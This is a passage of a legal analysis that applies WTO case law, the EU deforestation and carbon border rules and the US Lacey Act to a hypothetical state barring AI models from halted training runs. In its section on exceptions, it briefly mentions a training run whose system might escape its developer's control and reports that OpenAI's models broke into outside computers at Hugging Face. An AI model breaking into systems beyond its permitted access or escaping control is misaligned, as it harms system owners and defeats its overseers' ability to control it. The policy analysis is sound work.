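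The ban at first covered only 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, which had three years to adapt. In December 1995, after an environmental group sued, an American trade court ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which gave other exporters four months. In October 1996 the court ruled that shrimp from an uncertified country could not be imported even if the trawler that caught them had used the device. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand began their WTO complaint the same day.

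### The legal test, step by step

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids members to ban imports. The panel found that the United States had broken this rule, and the United States did not appeal that finding. The United States relied on Article XX, which lists acceptable reasons for breaking the treaty's other rules. These include protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, and conserving exhaustible natural resources. A state that invokes an exception has to show that its measure qualifies.

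The United States relied mainly on the exception in world trade law for conserving "exhaustible natural resources." India, Pakistan and Thailand replied that the phrase covered resources like minerals and excluded animals, because animals reproduce. The Appellate Body disagreed because people can use up a species just as they can use up oil. It added that judges should read the phrase, written 50 years earlier, in light of present environmental concerns.

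The measure must then have the required connection to its aim. A measure to protect morals or health must be "necessary", so panels weigh its contribution to the aim against the trade it restricts and ask whether a less restrictive alternative would work as well. A conservation measure need only "relate to" conservation, but the state must restrict its own producers too. Section 609 met this test because it was reasonably well targeted, letting in farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters without turtles, and because American trawlers also had to use the device.

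Finally, the opening clause of Article XX forbids a state to apply its measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or disguises a restriction on trade. A measure with a good aim still fails this test if officials apply it unfairly.

The panel had started with the opening clause of Article XX and never reached the listed exceptions. It reasoned that if one country could demand that exporters adopt its policies, every country could, and exporters would face conflicting demands for the same product. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, holding that conditions set by the importing country alone may be a common feature of the measures Article XX allows, and that ruling them all out would make most of the exceptions useless. A process-based condition is therefore not unlawful just because one country set it, although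 exporters could still face the conflicting demands that worried the panel.

### How close a link the importing state needs

Most of the turtles were in other countries' waters, so the judges had to consider whether the United States could protect them. They found a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States because all five species covered by the law occur in American waters and migrate long distances. They declined to say whether the natural resources exception has a jurisdictional limit or what that limit would be.

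For territorial extension in Scott's sense, the arrival of shrimp at an American port would be a sufficient link. The Appellate Body looked instead for a link between the state and what it wanted to protect. If Article XX requires that link, a ban meant to save a species found only in the Bay of Bengal would fail, however many shrimp the United States imported. If it doesn't, a country can use access to its market to protect anything the exceptions cover, anywhere in the world.

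### Why the United States lost in 1998 and won in 2001

The Appellate Body accepted the law's purpose but ruled in October 1998 that American officials were applying it unfairly. It had four main criticisms:

- Officials demanded essentially the same programme as the American one and did not ask whether it suited conditions elsewhere. They even refused shrimp caught with the right device if the country was uncertified, which was hard to explain as a way of saving turtles.
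- The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants before banning their shrimp.
- The Caribbean group had three years to comply and received more help with the technology. The others had four months, and India alone told the judges that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets.
- An applicant had no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

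The United States kept Section 609 but changed how it applied the law. Under guidelines issued in July 1999, a country could qualify with a comparably effective programme, even one that did not use turtle excluder devices. Shrimp caught with the devices could enter even from uncertified countries. A country that seemed likely to be denied certification would receive an explanation and a chance to respond. American diplomats also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

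Malaysia challenged the revised ban, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement, because otherwise any country could offer to negotiate over its own standards, fail to reach a deal, and then impose them. In October 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument because such a duty would give every negotiating partner a veto. The United States only had to make negotiating efforts comparable to those it had made in the Americas, and it had done so. The ban was lawful as long as those efforts continued.

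Malaysia had identified a real weakness, since a powerful importer can negotiate in good faith while knowing it will get its way if the talks fail. But the judges' answer also protects the importer from a country that refuses to talk. The United States kept its ban, and the exporters gained more time, more choice of methods and a fairer procedure.

### Seals and palm oil

The EU's 2009 ban on seal products tested whether moral concerns could justify restricting trade. The ban responded to EU citizens' distress at cruel hunting inside and outside Europe, with exceptions for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and for some hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained. In May 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals but found that the EU had applied it in a discriminatory way. According to Mondaq, the indigenous exception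 mainly benefited hunters from Greenland. The EU tightened its exceptions the following year and kept the ban.

The judges again left the question of jurisdiction open, noting that neither side had argued it. *The Appellate Body Just Wants To Point Out that It Won't Be Addressing Extra-Territoriality* (2014), a post on a trade law blog, complained that the relevant paragraph raised the author's hopes only to disappoint them. Even so, the ruling made the required link easier to find, because the concerns belonged to people living in Europe and no animal had to migrate into European waters.

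The palm oil disputes were about climate change. When farmers grow crops for fuel on existing farmland, food production may move into forests elsewhere, a process called indirect land-use change. The EU limits how much crop-based fuel its members can count towards their renewable energy targets. It sets a tighter cap, followed by a phase-out, for crops with a high risk of causing this change, which in practice meant palm oil. Producers could avoid the tighter rule by certifying that their crop posed a low risk. Fuel companies had less reason to buy palm oil fuel, though the EU did not ban it. Indonesia filed a complaint in December 2019 and Malaysia followed in January 2021, according to the European Commission (2024).

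The WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States – Certain Measures Concerning Palm Oil* (2024), the panel report on Malaysia's complaint, separately discusses the fact that the farming happens outside the EU. The panel still accepted the EU's aim and stressed that climate change is a global problem. But it found faults in the criteria for low-risk certification and in the EU's review of the data behind its classification of crops. According to FAO (2024), the cap and phase-out were valid, but flaws in their design and implementation caused arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination.

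The January 2025 report on Indonesia's complaint was similar. The panel found shortcomings in how the EU had prepared, published and administered its rules (The Jakarta Post, *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions*, 2025). The EU told other members that its framework was compatible with WTO law "provided certain changes are made" (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2025). The academic article *Biofuelling up* argues that the two panels were notably receptive to the special features of climate regulation.

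The palm oil reports help a state that regulates a global danger, but they don't settle the jurisdictional question. They come from panels, not the Appellate Body, and they concern climate change, which governments have long recognised in treaties. Governments have not similarly agreed that a particular kind of AI training is dangerous. The EU's newer deforestation rule and carbon border charge face the same jurisdictional uncertainty.

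### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO has separate treaties for goods and services, so State A would first have to know which one applies to a barred model. GATT would cover a robot, car or hard drive that arrives at a port with the model inside it. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would cover a subscription to a chatbot on a server in State B, which is a service supplied across a border. Downloaded weights are harder to classify because the customer keeps them like a product, but no physical object enters the country. WTO members have argued for years about how to classify downloaded software.

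GATS gives foreign suppliers fewer automatic rights than GATT does. GATT prohibits import bans unless an exception applies. Under GATS, a member promises market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers only for the services on its own list of commitments. It must treat all foreign countries equally whether or not a service is on the list, unless it has claimed an exemption.

The United States and the EU both made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to large language models, but those commitments may cover such access anyway. In 2009 the Appellate Body read a Chinese commitment on distributing sound recordings to include online distribution, reasoning that the meaning of a general term can change with technology. State B could make the same argument about "data processing". State A would reply that a chatbot is a new kind of service, and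 perhaps that one used as a tutor or legal adviser belongs under education or legal services, for which its commitments may be much narrower.

A dispute over online betting shows how far a commitment can reach. The United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreigners, apparently without thinking of gambling. Antigua complained that American law prevented its companies from taking bets over the internet, and in 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that a total ban was equivalent to a quota of zero. A bar on one halted run is less drastic because other foreign models could still enter. State A could present it as a safety standard that one supplier had failed to meet. State B would then have to argue mainly that its developer was treated worse than similar developers from elsewhere.

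State B may still have a complaint after the training moves, even if the developer is State A's own company. Under GATS, the origin of a service supplied across a border depends on the territory from which the supplier provides it, so State B can claim the service as its own if the servers are there.

### Which exception would fit?

GATS has no exception for natural resources, so State A couldn't use the relatively easy test that the shrimp ban passed. Its exceptions for life and health and for public morals and public order both require a measure to be necessary. The public order exception applies only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to one of society's fundamental interests.

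If tests showed that the finished model helped users make biological weapons, the life and health exception would fit well. State B would ask why State A couldn't require a filter or restrict access to vetted customers. State A would need evidence that such measures fail, for example because users can easily get around the filter. The location of the training would hardly matter, since the threat is to people in State A.

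The argument is harder if State A barred the model because the training run itself was dangerous, for example because the system might have escaped its developer's control. The bar could then serve mainly to discourage the next run, so a panel would want to know whether State A's market is large enough to influence developers. It would also want to know whether developers could recover their costs elsewhere or by using the model internally, because the bar would contribute little if they could.

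The danger could still satisfy a "sufficient nexus" test. Like the turtles, a system that can break into outside computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, doesn't stay in one country's territory. The link would be much weaker if State A's only complaint were that the developer disobeyed its order. The seal ruling suggests that State A could instead rely on its citizens' moral objection to reckless training. It would need to show that they hold this view, and the obvious evidence would be how it treats similar training at home.

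The national security exception gives a government more freedom. Both treaties let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". This exception has no opening clause against discrimination, so a state can use it to single out one country.

The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies, but panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure had a plausible connection to it. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend its steel and aluminium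 tariffs, finding that the dispute over world steel capacity was not serious enough to count as an emergency.

A disagreement between State A and State B about safe training would probably not be enough to meet this test. State A would have a better case if State B's armed forces were using the model against it, or if the two countries were already close to conflict. State A could also invoke the clause on supplies to a military establishment, but that clause wouldn't cover a model sold to schools and accountants.

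### A state that lets its own developers continue

In the gambling case, the Appellate Body accepted that the American ban on online betting protected public morals and public order. But an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take bets remotely, and the United States couldn't show that the ban restricted them as much as foreign companies. Its defense therefore failed under the opening clause.

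State A would have the same problem if it barred a model trained in State B while one of its own laboratories finished a similar run. Calling the domestic run research, or deploying the resulting model only internally, wouldn't solve this if the stated reason for the bar was the danger of training. Different treatment could be fair if the risks were different. If the domestic laboratory had passed the tests that the halted run failed, State A could cite those results to justify the difference, but it would need to let the foreign developer take the tests too.

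This is a problem for any rule that permanently bars models from halted runs. Suppose State A stopped a run because the developer had no way to shut the system down safely. The developer then moves to State B, installs a good shutdown mechanism and completes the training under State B's supervision. If State A still refuses the model because of the old order, it is acting like the American officials who refused shrimp caught with the right device because the exporting country had no certificate. A rule that let the developer show that its later safeguards were comparably effective would be much easier to defend. But it would also let developers continue a halted run and seek approval afterwards, so the halt would work more like a demand for better safeguards than a prohibition.

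Sometimes no safeguard would answer State A's objection, for example if State A thought that nobody should train a model above a certain capability. A permanent bar would then be consistent with that objection, provided that State A enforced the same limit at home.

State A would also have to give the developer a hearing, written reasons and a way to appeal. It should offer serious talks to State B and other countries that host large training runs before it bars their models. If a run lasts only three months, State A could hardly finish those talks in time, so it should start them before it needs to stop a run.

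### Enforcement without an Appellate Body

The United States began blocking appointments to the Appellate Body during the first Trump administration, and since December 2019 the body has not had the three members it needs to hear a case. American complaints about the body predate that administration. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists among them late reports, former members deciding cases after their terms ended, and reviews of panels' factual findings.

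WTO members can still bring complaints, and panels still rule on them. But a losing country can file an appeal that nobody can hear, which prevents members from adopting the panel's report. Without adoption, the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The United States filed such appeals after losing the steel cases in 2022.

The palm oil disputes show that the system can still work when both sides want it to. Neither the EU nor Indonesia appealed, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, and the EU agreed with Malaysia to correct its rules by 1 January 2026. But the EU had won most of the argument and had little to lose by accepting the rest. A government that had barred an AI model it thought could cause a catastrophe would be less willing to give way.

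Some WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil, have agreed to use arbitration in place of the missing appeals process. If State A and State B both belonged to this group, the loser couldn't block the result. The United States doesn't belong, so an American ban would be largely safe from binding review. So would another state's ban on American models, if that state appealed.

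Even a working tribunal would be slow compared with AI development. The shrimp dispute took five years from the first complaint to the final ruling. Malaysia waited three years for its palm oil report, and the EU then had almost two more years to comply. The WTO normally requires a losing state to change its rules for the future and doesn't award compensation for past losses. A developer might sell a frontier model for only a year or two before replacing it, so State B could win its case after the barred model had become worthless, and the ruling would then help only later models.

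State B could also turn to a trade agreement, since some have their own courts or panels and rules written for digital products. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, forbids each country to discriminate against the others' digital products, which avoids some of the argument over goods and services. The developer might also sue in State A's courts, as Kaspersky or Anthropic's customers could in their cases.

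State B could also retaliate without permission. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can impose countermeasures when an opponent blocks a ruling with an appeal that nobody can hear. Retaliation works best for large economies. After the gambling case, arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property, but that sum was tiny for the United States. A small country that hosted a halted training run would probably need a larger country's support to put real pressure on State A.

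## Timber, deforestation and breaches of foreign law

The shrimp exporters objected that the United States had turned its own fishing policy into a condition of entry. A government can avoid much of this objection by applying the exporting country's rules. Under the Lacey Act, a company commits an offence in the United States if it deals in timber cut in breach of the law of the country where it grew. The EU relied on local law in much the same way for ten years before deciding this was not enough. Its new deforestation regulation also depends on whether the land was still forest at the end of 2020.

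### Why the EU stopped relying on local law alone

The EU's 2010 timber regulation prohibited companies from selling wood harvested illegally under the law of the country where it was cut. An official review found that the regulation had improved forest management in some countries but had not met its goals. The preamble to the EU's deforestation regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), gives two reasons for going further.

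The EU Deforestation Regulation requires more than compliance with local law for two reasons. First, much deforestation is legal. The regulation's preamble cites an estimate that about 30% of the forest cleared for commercial farming in tropical countries between 2013 and 2019 was cleared lawfully. Brazil's Forest Code, for example, generally lets a landowner in the Amazon clear up to a fifth of the property. Second, a test based only on local law could tempt governments to weaken their laws to keep their exporters' access to the European market. A country that wants data centres could likewise legalise any AI training run.

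### What the deforestation regulation requires

The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them, such as beef, chocolate and furniture. The EU chose these commodities because of their share of the deforestation that its consumption causes. Research cited in the preamble attributes 34% of that deforestation to palm oil and 32.8% to soya, but only 7.5% to cocoa and 3.4% to rubber.

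Nobody may sell these goods in the Union, or export them from it, unless they are deforestation-free, were produced in compliance with the relevant law of the country of production, and are covered by a due diligence statement. In this statement, the company that first places the goods on the market declares that it has investigated their origin and found no more than a negligible risk that they break the rules.

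"Deforestation-free" means the goods come from land that has not been converted from forest to farming since 31 December 2020. The regulation defines forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees taller than five metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. The rule applies even where local law allows the clearing, so a Brazilian rancher who lawfully cleared part of his land in 2022 can't sell cattle from that land in Europe. Wood must also have been harvested without degrading the forest after the same date, for example by turning a primary forest into a plantation.

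The legality condition covers eight areas of local law, including land rights, environmental protection, labour rights, taxes and corruption. Cocoa from a farm that has grown it since 1990 would therefore meet the deforestation condition but fail the legality condition if the farmer has no right to use the land. Legally produced goods can also fail the deforestation condition.

### One cocoa shipment

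Suppose a Belgian company imports 25 tonnes of cocoa beans from a cooperative in Côte d'Ivoire. If a typical member farms three hectares and harvests 1.5 tonnes a year, the shipment contains the annual crop of about 17 farms.

The importer needs the location and harvest dates of all 17 cocoa plots. For a plot of up to four hectares, one point of latitude and longitude is enough, given to six decimal places, or about 11 centimetres. A larger plot needs a polygon of its boundary. The importer compares these locations with satellite images and finds that one farmer cleared a hectare of forest on his plot in 2022. This disqualifies all the cocoa from that plot, including beans from trees his father planted. If the cooperative has already mixed his beans with the others, the importer can't show which sacks are free of them.

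Even if the cooperative keeps his harvest apart and ships only the rest, the importer has to check that production was legal and assess wider risks, such as corruption, forged documents and mixing with beans of unknown origin. If a risk remains, the importer has to obtain more evidence, perhaps through an independent audit, before importing the beans. It then files the due diligence statement in an EU database and gives the reference number it receives to customs in Antwerp.

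A chocolate maker that buys the beans only has to record the number and keep details of its supplier and customers. Under the original text, a large chocolate maker would have had to confirm that the importer had done its checks properly and file its own statement.

### Inspections and penalties

The European Commission classifies countries as low, standard or high risk. In May 2025 it placed only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia in the high-risk class. Côte d'Ivoire is standard risk, while neighbouring Ghana is low risk, so an importer of Ghanaian cocoa can normally skip the full risk assessment but still collects the coordinates.

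A country's risk class also determines what share of companies national authorities must inspect. Each year they must check at least 1% of the companies dealing in goods from low-risk countries, 3% for standard risk and 9% for high risk. For high-risk countries they must also check 9% of the goods. If 1,000 companies brought Ivorian and other standard-risk cocoa into Belgium, inspectors would have to check only 30 of them a year, although outsiders can submit evidence against the rest.

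Inspectors can use satellite data, and chemical or DNA tests can help identify a tree's species or where it grew. Inspectors can visit a farm abroad only if the host government agrees. No comparable test can identify the origin of a model's weights, so an AI regulator would depend much more on the developer's records. Satellite images of a data centre do not show which run its chips are performing.

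Member states must allow fines of at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the Union, so a company with €500 million in EU sales could be fined €20 million or more. They can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them, and temporarily ban the company from selling such products. At the border, authorities can hold a suspect shipment for three working days, or longer if needed. The EU plans an electronic link that will automatically tell customs which shipments to stop, but *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), which amended the original rules, delayed it from June 2028 to December 2029.

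### A cut-off date in the past

The EU adopted the regulation in May 2023, but it bars goods produced on land deforested after 31 December 2020. According to the preamble, a later date would have encouraged landowners to clear forest while legislators were still negotiating. The date also matched international pledges to halt deforestation by 2020, so exporters could not say that the aim was new. To soften the effect, the EU exempted goods produced before the regulation entered into force and gave companies time to prepare.

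The date is strict. A farmer who cleared his land on 2 January 2021 can't sell to Europe, however well he looks after the land afterwards, but he could if he had cleared it three days earlier. This is harsher than the revised American shrimp rules, which let an exporting country regain access by changing its fishing methods. But if old clearings became acceptable after a few years, the rule would reward landowners who could afford to wait.

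A state that wanted to keep models produced by dangerous training runs off its market would face a similar choice. If it announced in March that the rule would cover runs starting in September, developers would hurry to start theirs in August. A date in the past would remove that incentive but penalise developers for training that was allowed at the time. A bar on one halted run avoids most of this problem because the order provides the date. The developer knows from then on that it may lose access to the market if it continues training, and the state need not penalise it for earlier computation.

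The state would still need to know what happened after that date. Satellite archives show whether a forest was standing at the end of 2020, even if nobody kept records at the time, but no public archive shows what a data centre was computing on a given day.

### Two postponements

The main duties were due to apply from 30 December 2024. In October 2024 the Commission proposed a one-year delay after requests from industries and governments around the world, and legislators agreed. In 2025 the Commission proposed further changes, mainly because the database might not cope with the number of statements. Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR* adds that businesses and several member states had also called for more time.

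The December 2025 amendment moved the date to 30 December 2026 for medium and large companies and 30 June 2027 for most micro and small ones. It also created a lighter regime for small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods on the European market. They file one declaration and can give a postal address instead of coordinates. This mostly helps European farmers and foresters. A Ghanaian cocoa farmer who sells to a cooperative doesn't place anything on the European market himself, so the importer still needs his coordinates.

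The legislators also told the Commission to look for further simplifications by April 2026. In *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026* (2026), the National Law Review expected the Commission to avoid reopening the main text, because a third delay could threaten the law's existence. In May the Commission issued new guidance and proposed no further changes to the main text, according to the law firm Linklaters. In July it removed leather and retreaded tyres from the law's product list and added soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission Completes Simplification Package Presented in May 2026*.

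*New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reports that officials running a September 2026 webinar for Australian exporters left little doubt that the rules would start on time. Late in the year, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *EUDR. Coraz mniej czasu na uporządkowanie łańcucha dostaw* still gave 30 December 2026 as the start date. At the start of December, therefore, no company had yet had to comply. But the delays never moved the cut-off date for clearing land, so land cleared in 2021 remains disqualified.

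### Objections, costs and other buyers

In September 2023 the governments of 17 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, complained in a joint letter that the regulation ignored local conditions and their own laws. They also objected that the EU would grade their countries on its own. The regulation meets part of this objection by giving a country notice and a chance to reply before the Commission changes its class, but the Commission still decides.

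Small farmers have the most trouble supplying the evidence. The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year* reports that many Kenyan coffee growers were struggling to meet the requirements, which include providing coordinates, and that many countries had uncoordinated systems for tracking farm data. A grower who has never cleared any forest can therefore lose European buyers for lack of paperwork. The United States also complained, and the EU promised in a joint trade statement in August 2025 to address the concerns of American producers. OFI Magazine reports that the May 2026 review left the main American requests unmet, and according to Jones Day the Commission did not introduce simpler rules for whole countries.

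The Commission estimates that its simplifications will cut annual compliance costs by about 75%, according to ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs*. The Commission proposed the law, and it made this forecast before the main duties applied. Importers have already paid some of the remaining cost, because many prepared for deadlines that the EU later postponed.

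Nobody can yet measure how much trade the regulation will divert, but the EU's own projection suggests that its effect on deforestation would be limited. Without the regulation, European demand for six of the commodities would cause about 248,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030. The world loses about 10 million hectares of forest a year, so even perfect enforcement would prevent only about 2.5% of deforestation unless producers also changed their practices for other markets.

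How likely exporters are to divert goods from deforested land to other markets depends on the commodity. China buys roughly 70% of Brazil's soya exports, so Brazilian traders could send soya from old fields to Europe and soya from newly cleared land to China without reducing deforestation. Europe is a much more important customer for West African cocoa, and exporters there would find it harder to replace. The European Union acknowledges in the preamble to its deforestation regulation that its share of demand is falling, and says its policy should aim to influence the global market and not only its own suppliers.

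### How the Lacey Act borrows foreign law

Congress passed the Lacey Act in 1900 to help American states enforce their game laws. In the 1890s, hunters killed game birds in states that protected them and sold the birds in cities elsewhere, where the first state's officials had no authority. The Act made it a federal offence to ship illegally killed game across state lines. In 1935, Congress extended the ban to wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, and in 2008 to timber and most other plants.

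A violation has two parts. Someone must have taken, possessed, transported or sold the plant in breach of a relevant law, and someone, not necessarily the same person, must then have imported, sold, bought or otherwise dealt in it in American or international commerce. American prosecutors charge the importer in Tennessee with dealing in the wood, not the logger in Madagascar with illegal logging. The offence takes place in the United States, and the foreign law only determines whether the wood is tainted.

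For plants, the Lacey Act enforces only foreign laws that protect plants or deal with theft, logging in parks and reserves, harvesting without authorisation, unpaid royalties or taxes, and limits on exports. Importers must also declare the species, quantity, value and country of harvest of many wood products. The act exempts common food crops, so it would not apply to cocoa from an illegally cleared forest.

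The prosecution doesn't need a foreign conviction, but it must persuade an American court that someone broke the foreign law. This can be awkward if the foreign government changes its position, as in *United States v. McNab* (2003). American prosecutors had won convictions against seafood dealers for importing lobster tails caught and packed in breach of Honduran rules, and three of the defendants received prison sentences of about eight years. Honduran officials had helped the prosecution, but their government later argued that some of the rules were invalid. The federal appeals court upheld the convictions because the rules had been in force at the time of the shipments, and because American courts had to be able to rely on what foreign officials originally told them.

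### What the importer has to know

The penalties depend on the importer's state of mind:

- An importer who knew that the wood was illegal can face up to five years in prison.
- One who did not know, but would have found out by taking due care, commits a lesser crime with a maximum of one year.
- Failing to take due care can also lead to civil fines.
- The government can confiscate illegal wood even from an owner who took every reasonable precaution.

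The act does not define due care. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, so a large timber company has to do more than a hobbyist who buys a single plank. Companies have less certainty under this standard than under the European rules, which specify the documents they need, but they do not have to make a declaration for every plot. The government also bears the burden of proof, so an importer with incomplete records may sell the goods unless prosecutors can show that they were illegal. The American rule on goods from Xinjiang, by contrast, presumes forced labour.

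### Gibson and Lumber Liquidators

Gibson, the guitar maker, used ebony from Madagascar for fingerboards. In 2006 Madagascar banned the harvest of ebony and the export of unfinished ebony products. An employee who visited the island in 2008 learned of the ban and told his superiors, but Gibson kept buying the wood through a supplier in Germany. Federal agents raided Gibson's premises in 2009 and again in 2011.

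In August 2012 Gibson reached an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution. It paid a $300,000 penalty and $50,000 to a conservation foundation, and gave up the ebony the government had seized, worth about $262,000. It also agreed to improve its checks on suppliers.

The 2011 raid concerned ebony and rosewood from India, and the government's case was much weaker. India restricted exports of unfinished wood, but it was unclear whether a fingerboard blank counted as unfinished. The Justice Department returned the Indian wood and agreed not to act against Gibson's future imports of these blanks unless the Indian government clarified that its law banned them. Gibson's chief executive had accused the government of overreach, and some members of Congress tried unsuccessfully to soften the act. The criticism was reasonable for the Indian wood, because an American company shouldn't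 risk prosecution over a customs classification that the foreign government itself has not settled. It is much weaker for the Madagascan ebony, because Gibson knew about the ban.

The case against Lumber Liquidators, a large flooring retailer, concerned oak flooring it bought from Chinese factories that used timber from the Russian Far East, where illegal logging was common. Its employees knew about the risk. The company's imports alone exceeded the legal oak harvest under one Russian logging permit by more than 800%. It also declared false species and countries of harvest to American customs.

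Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty in October 2015 to one felony for false import declarations and four Lacey Act misdemeanours. The penalties came to more than $13 million, including a $7.8 million criminal fine and over $3 million in a related civil forfeiture. The total was the largest penalty for illegal timber under the act, but only about 1.3% of the company's annual sales of nearly $1 billion. The company spent five years on probation under a compliance plan.

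A 2015 study by Jeffrey Prestemon, an economist at the US Forest Service, found that the 2008 amendment had raised prices and reduced American imports of some hardwood lumber and plywood from countries with a high risk of illegal logging. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, estimated in the same year that illegal wood imports had fallen by 32% to 44%. Both findings are indirect, because smugglers don't declare illegal wood. The amendment also came into force during a collapse in American house building, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

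The think tank Chatham House found in 2015 that global trade in illegal timber had not fallen over the previous decade, partly because demand had grown in China and other emerging economies. The American law probably made the United States a less attractive market for illegal wood without greatly reducing illegal logging worldwide.

### A halted run as a breach of foreign law

Suppose a third country, State C, has to decide whether to admit a model from a training run that State A halted and the developer finished in State B. State C could copy the EU's approach and bar models trained in a way it considers dangerous, but it would then need its own standard for safe training and evidence that the run did not meet it. Or it could copy the Lacey Act and make it an offence to sell, host or list a model whose training breached another state's order.

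Under the Lacey approach, State C doesn't need experts who can judge the training run, because State A has already judged it. An official order is also easier to prove than a weakness in a developer's safeguards, and State A would have a strong reason to supply the evidence. If enough countries adopted such a law, a developer that ignored one government would lose many markets at once, and State A would gain far more influence than its own market could give it.

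State C would also be acting on other governments' decisions, and some governments might halt a run to protect a domestic competitor or punish a political opponent. State C could limit the law to certain types of order, as Congress did for plants. For example, it could cover only orders that a government issued on safety grounds, published, and allowed the developer to challenge. The American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 would fail the publication test because the government never published its letter.

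### When the host state permits the run

Both the Lacey Act cases and the European legality condition depend on the law of the place of production. Gibson's wood was illegal because of Madagascan law, and Lumber Liquidators' because of Russian law. A logging company that loses its permit in Indonesia and obtains one in Papua New Guinea doesn't produce illegal timber in Papua New Guinea. Likewise, if the developer completes its training run in State B with State B's permission, the run is legal there.

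The timber cases help State C more if something crossed the border. Russian oak was still illegal after Chinese factories had turned it into flooring, whatever Chinese law allowed. A checkpoint resembles the oak, because it carries computation done in State A into the finished model. But the comparison is incomplete. The Russian oak was illegal from the moment the loggers cut it, while the computation in State A was presumably lawful until the order arrived. What matters is therefore what the order prohibited:

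- If State A forbade the developer to export or reuse the checkpoint, then moving it to State B broke State A's law on State A's own territory. This is close to the Madagascan export ban in the Gibson case.
- If State A only told the developer to stop computing at a particular data centre, the developer may have obeyed the order in full. State C would then have no breach to rely on.
- If the developer started again in State B with the same code and data, State C could rely only on an order that forbade the developer to train the model anywhere. State A might justify such an order by the developer's nationality, but State C would then be enforcing State A's law against conduct that State B allowed on its own territory.

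State B would object most strongly to a ban based on an order of the last kind. It could say that State C had put State A's judgement above State B's, although both had regulated the same run and international law gives neither priority. State C could answer that it is only refusing a product, but it would still need its own reason to follow State A rather than State B, such as evidence that the run was dangerous or a treaty in which it agreed to honour other members' orders.

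State A might also lift its order after the developer improved its safeguards, and State C would then have little reason to keep the model out. In *McNab* the court refused to reconsider after Honduras changed its position, which makes sense for a crime that has already happened. A continuing ban on sales would be easier to defend if it ended when the foreign order did.

The deforestation regulation's cut-off date applies whether or not local law allowed the clearing, so it does not depend on the host state. An AI rule could likewise exclude models trained with more than a given amount of computation and without specified safeguards, wherever the training took place. State B's permission would then make no difference. But State C would have to set that standard itself and apply it to its own developers, which it would not have to do under a rule based on another state's order.

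## The EU carbon border charge

Under the deforestation regulation, companies can't sell cocoa in the EU if it was grown on newly cleared land. Under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers may bring in as much high-emission steel as they like, but since January 2026 they have owed a charge that rises with the emissions from making it. The mechanism is a process-based condition because two identical steel coils can incur very different charges if they come from different furnaces.

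The EU adopted the charge in May 2023 to address the risk that its climate policy would push production abroad. European steelworks need allowances for their emissions, while many foreign competitors pay nothing. For years the EU prevented such moves by giving its steelworks free allowances, which also weakened their reason to cut emissions. It now plans to withdraw the free allowances in stages between 2026 and 2034 and phase in the border charge at the same rate.

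The charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Article 1 of the law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)564* (2023), applies it to goods "upon their importation" into the Union. The importer owes the money, so the EU does not have to collect it from foreign producers. But Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* notes that importers depend on those producers for most of the data.

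### From reporting to paying

From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers had to report emissions every quarter but paid nothing. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) reports that at first 8% to 11% of importers gave actual figures from the producer, while the others used default values, the EU's own estimates. Actual figures later covered 46% of reported imports in the third quarter of 2024 and 53% by mid-2025. For consignments over 1,000 tonnes, they covered at least 90%.

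The jump came in the quarter when importers could no longer freely choose default values. That reporting rule probably explains most of it, because nobody yet owed any money under the charge, though the Commission presents the jump as a success for the charge.

Importers now need certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The certificate price follows auction prices in the EU's emissions trading system. It was €75.36 for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 in the second and €82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). Certificate sales open in February 2027, and importers must surrender certificates for their 2026 imports by 30 September 2027.

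### One shipment of steel

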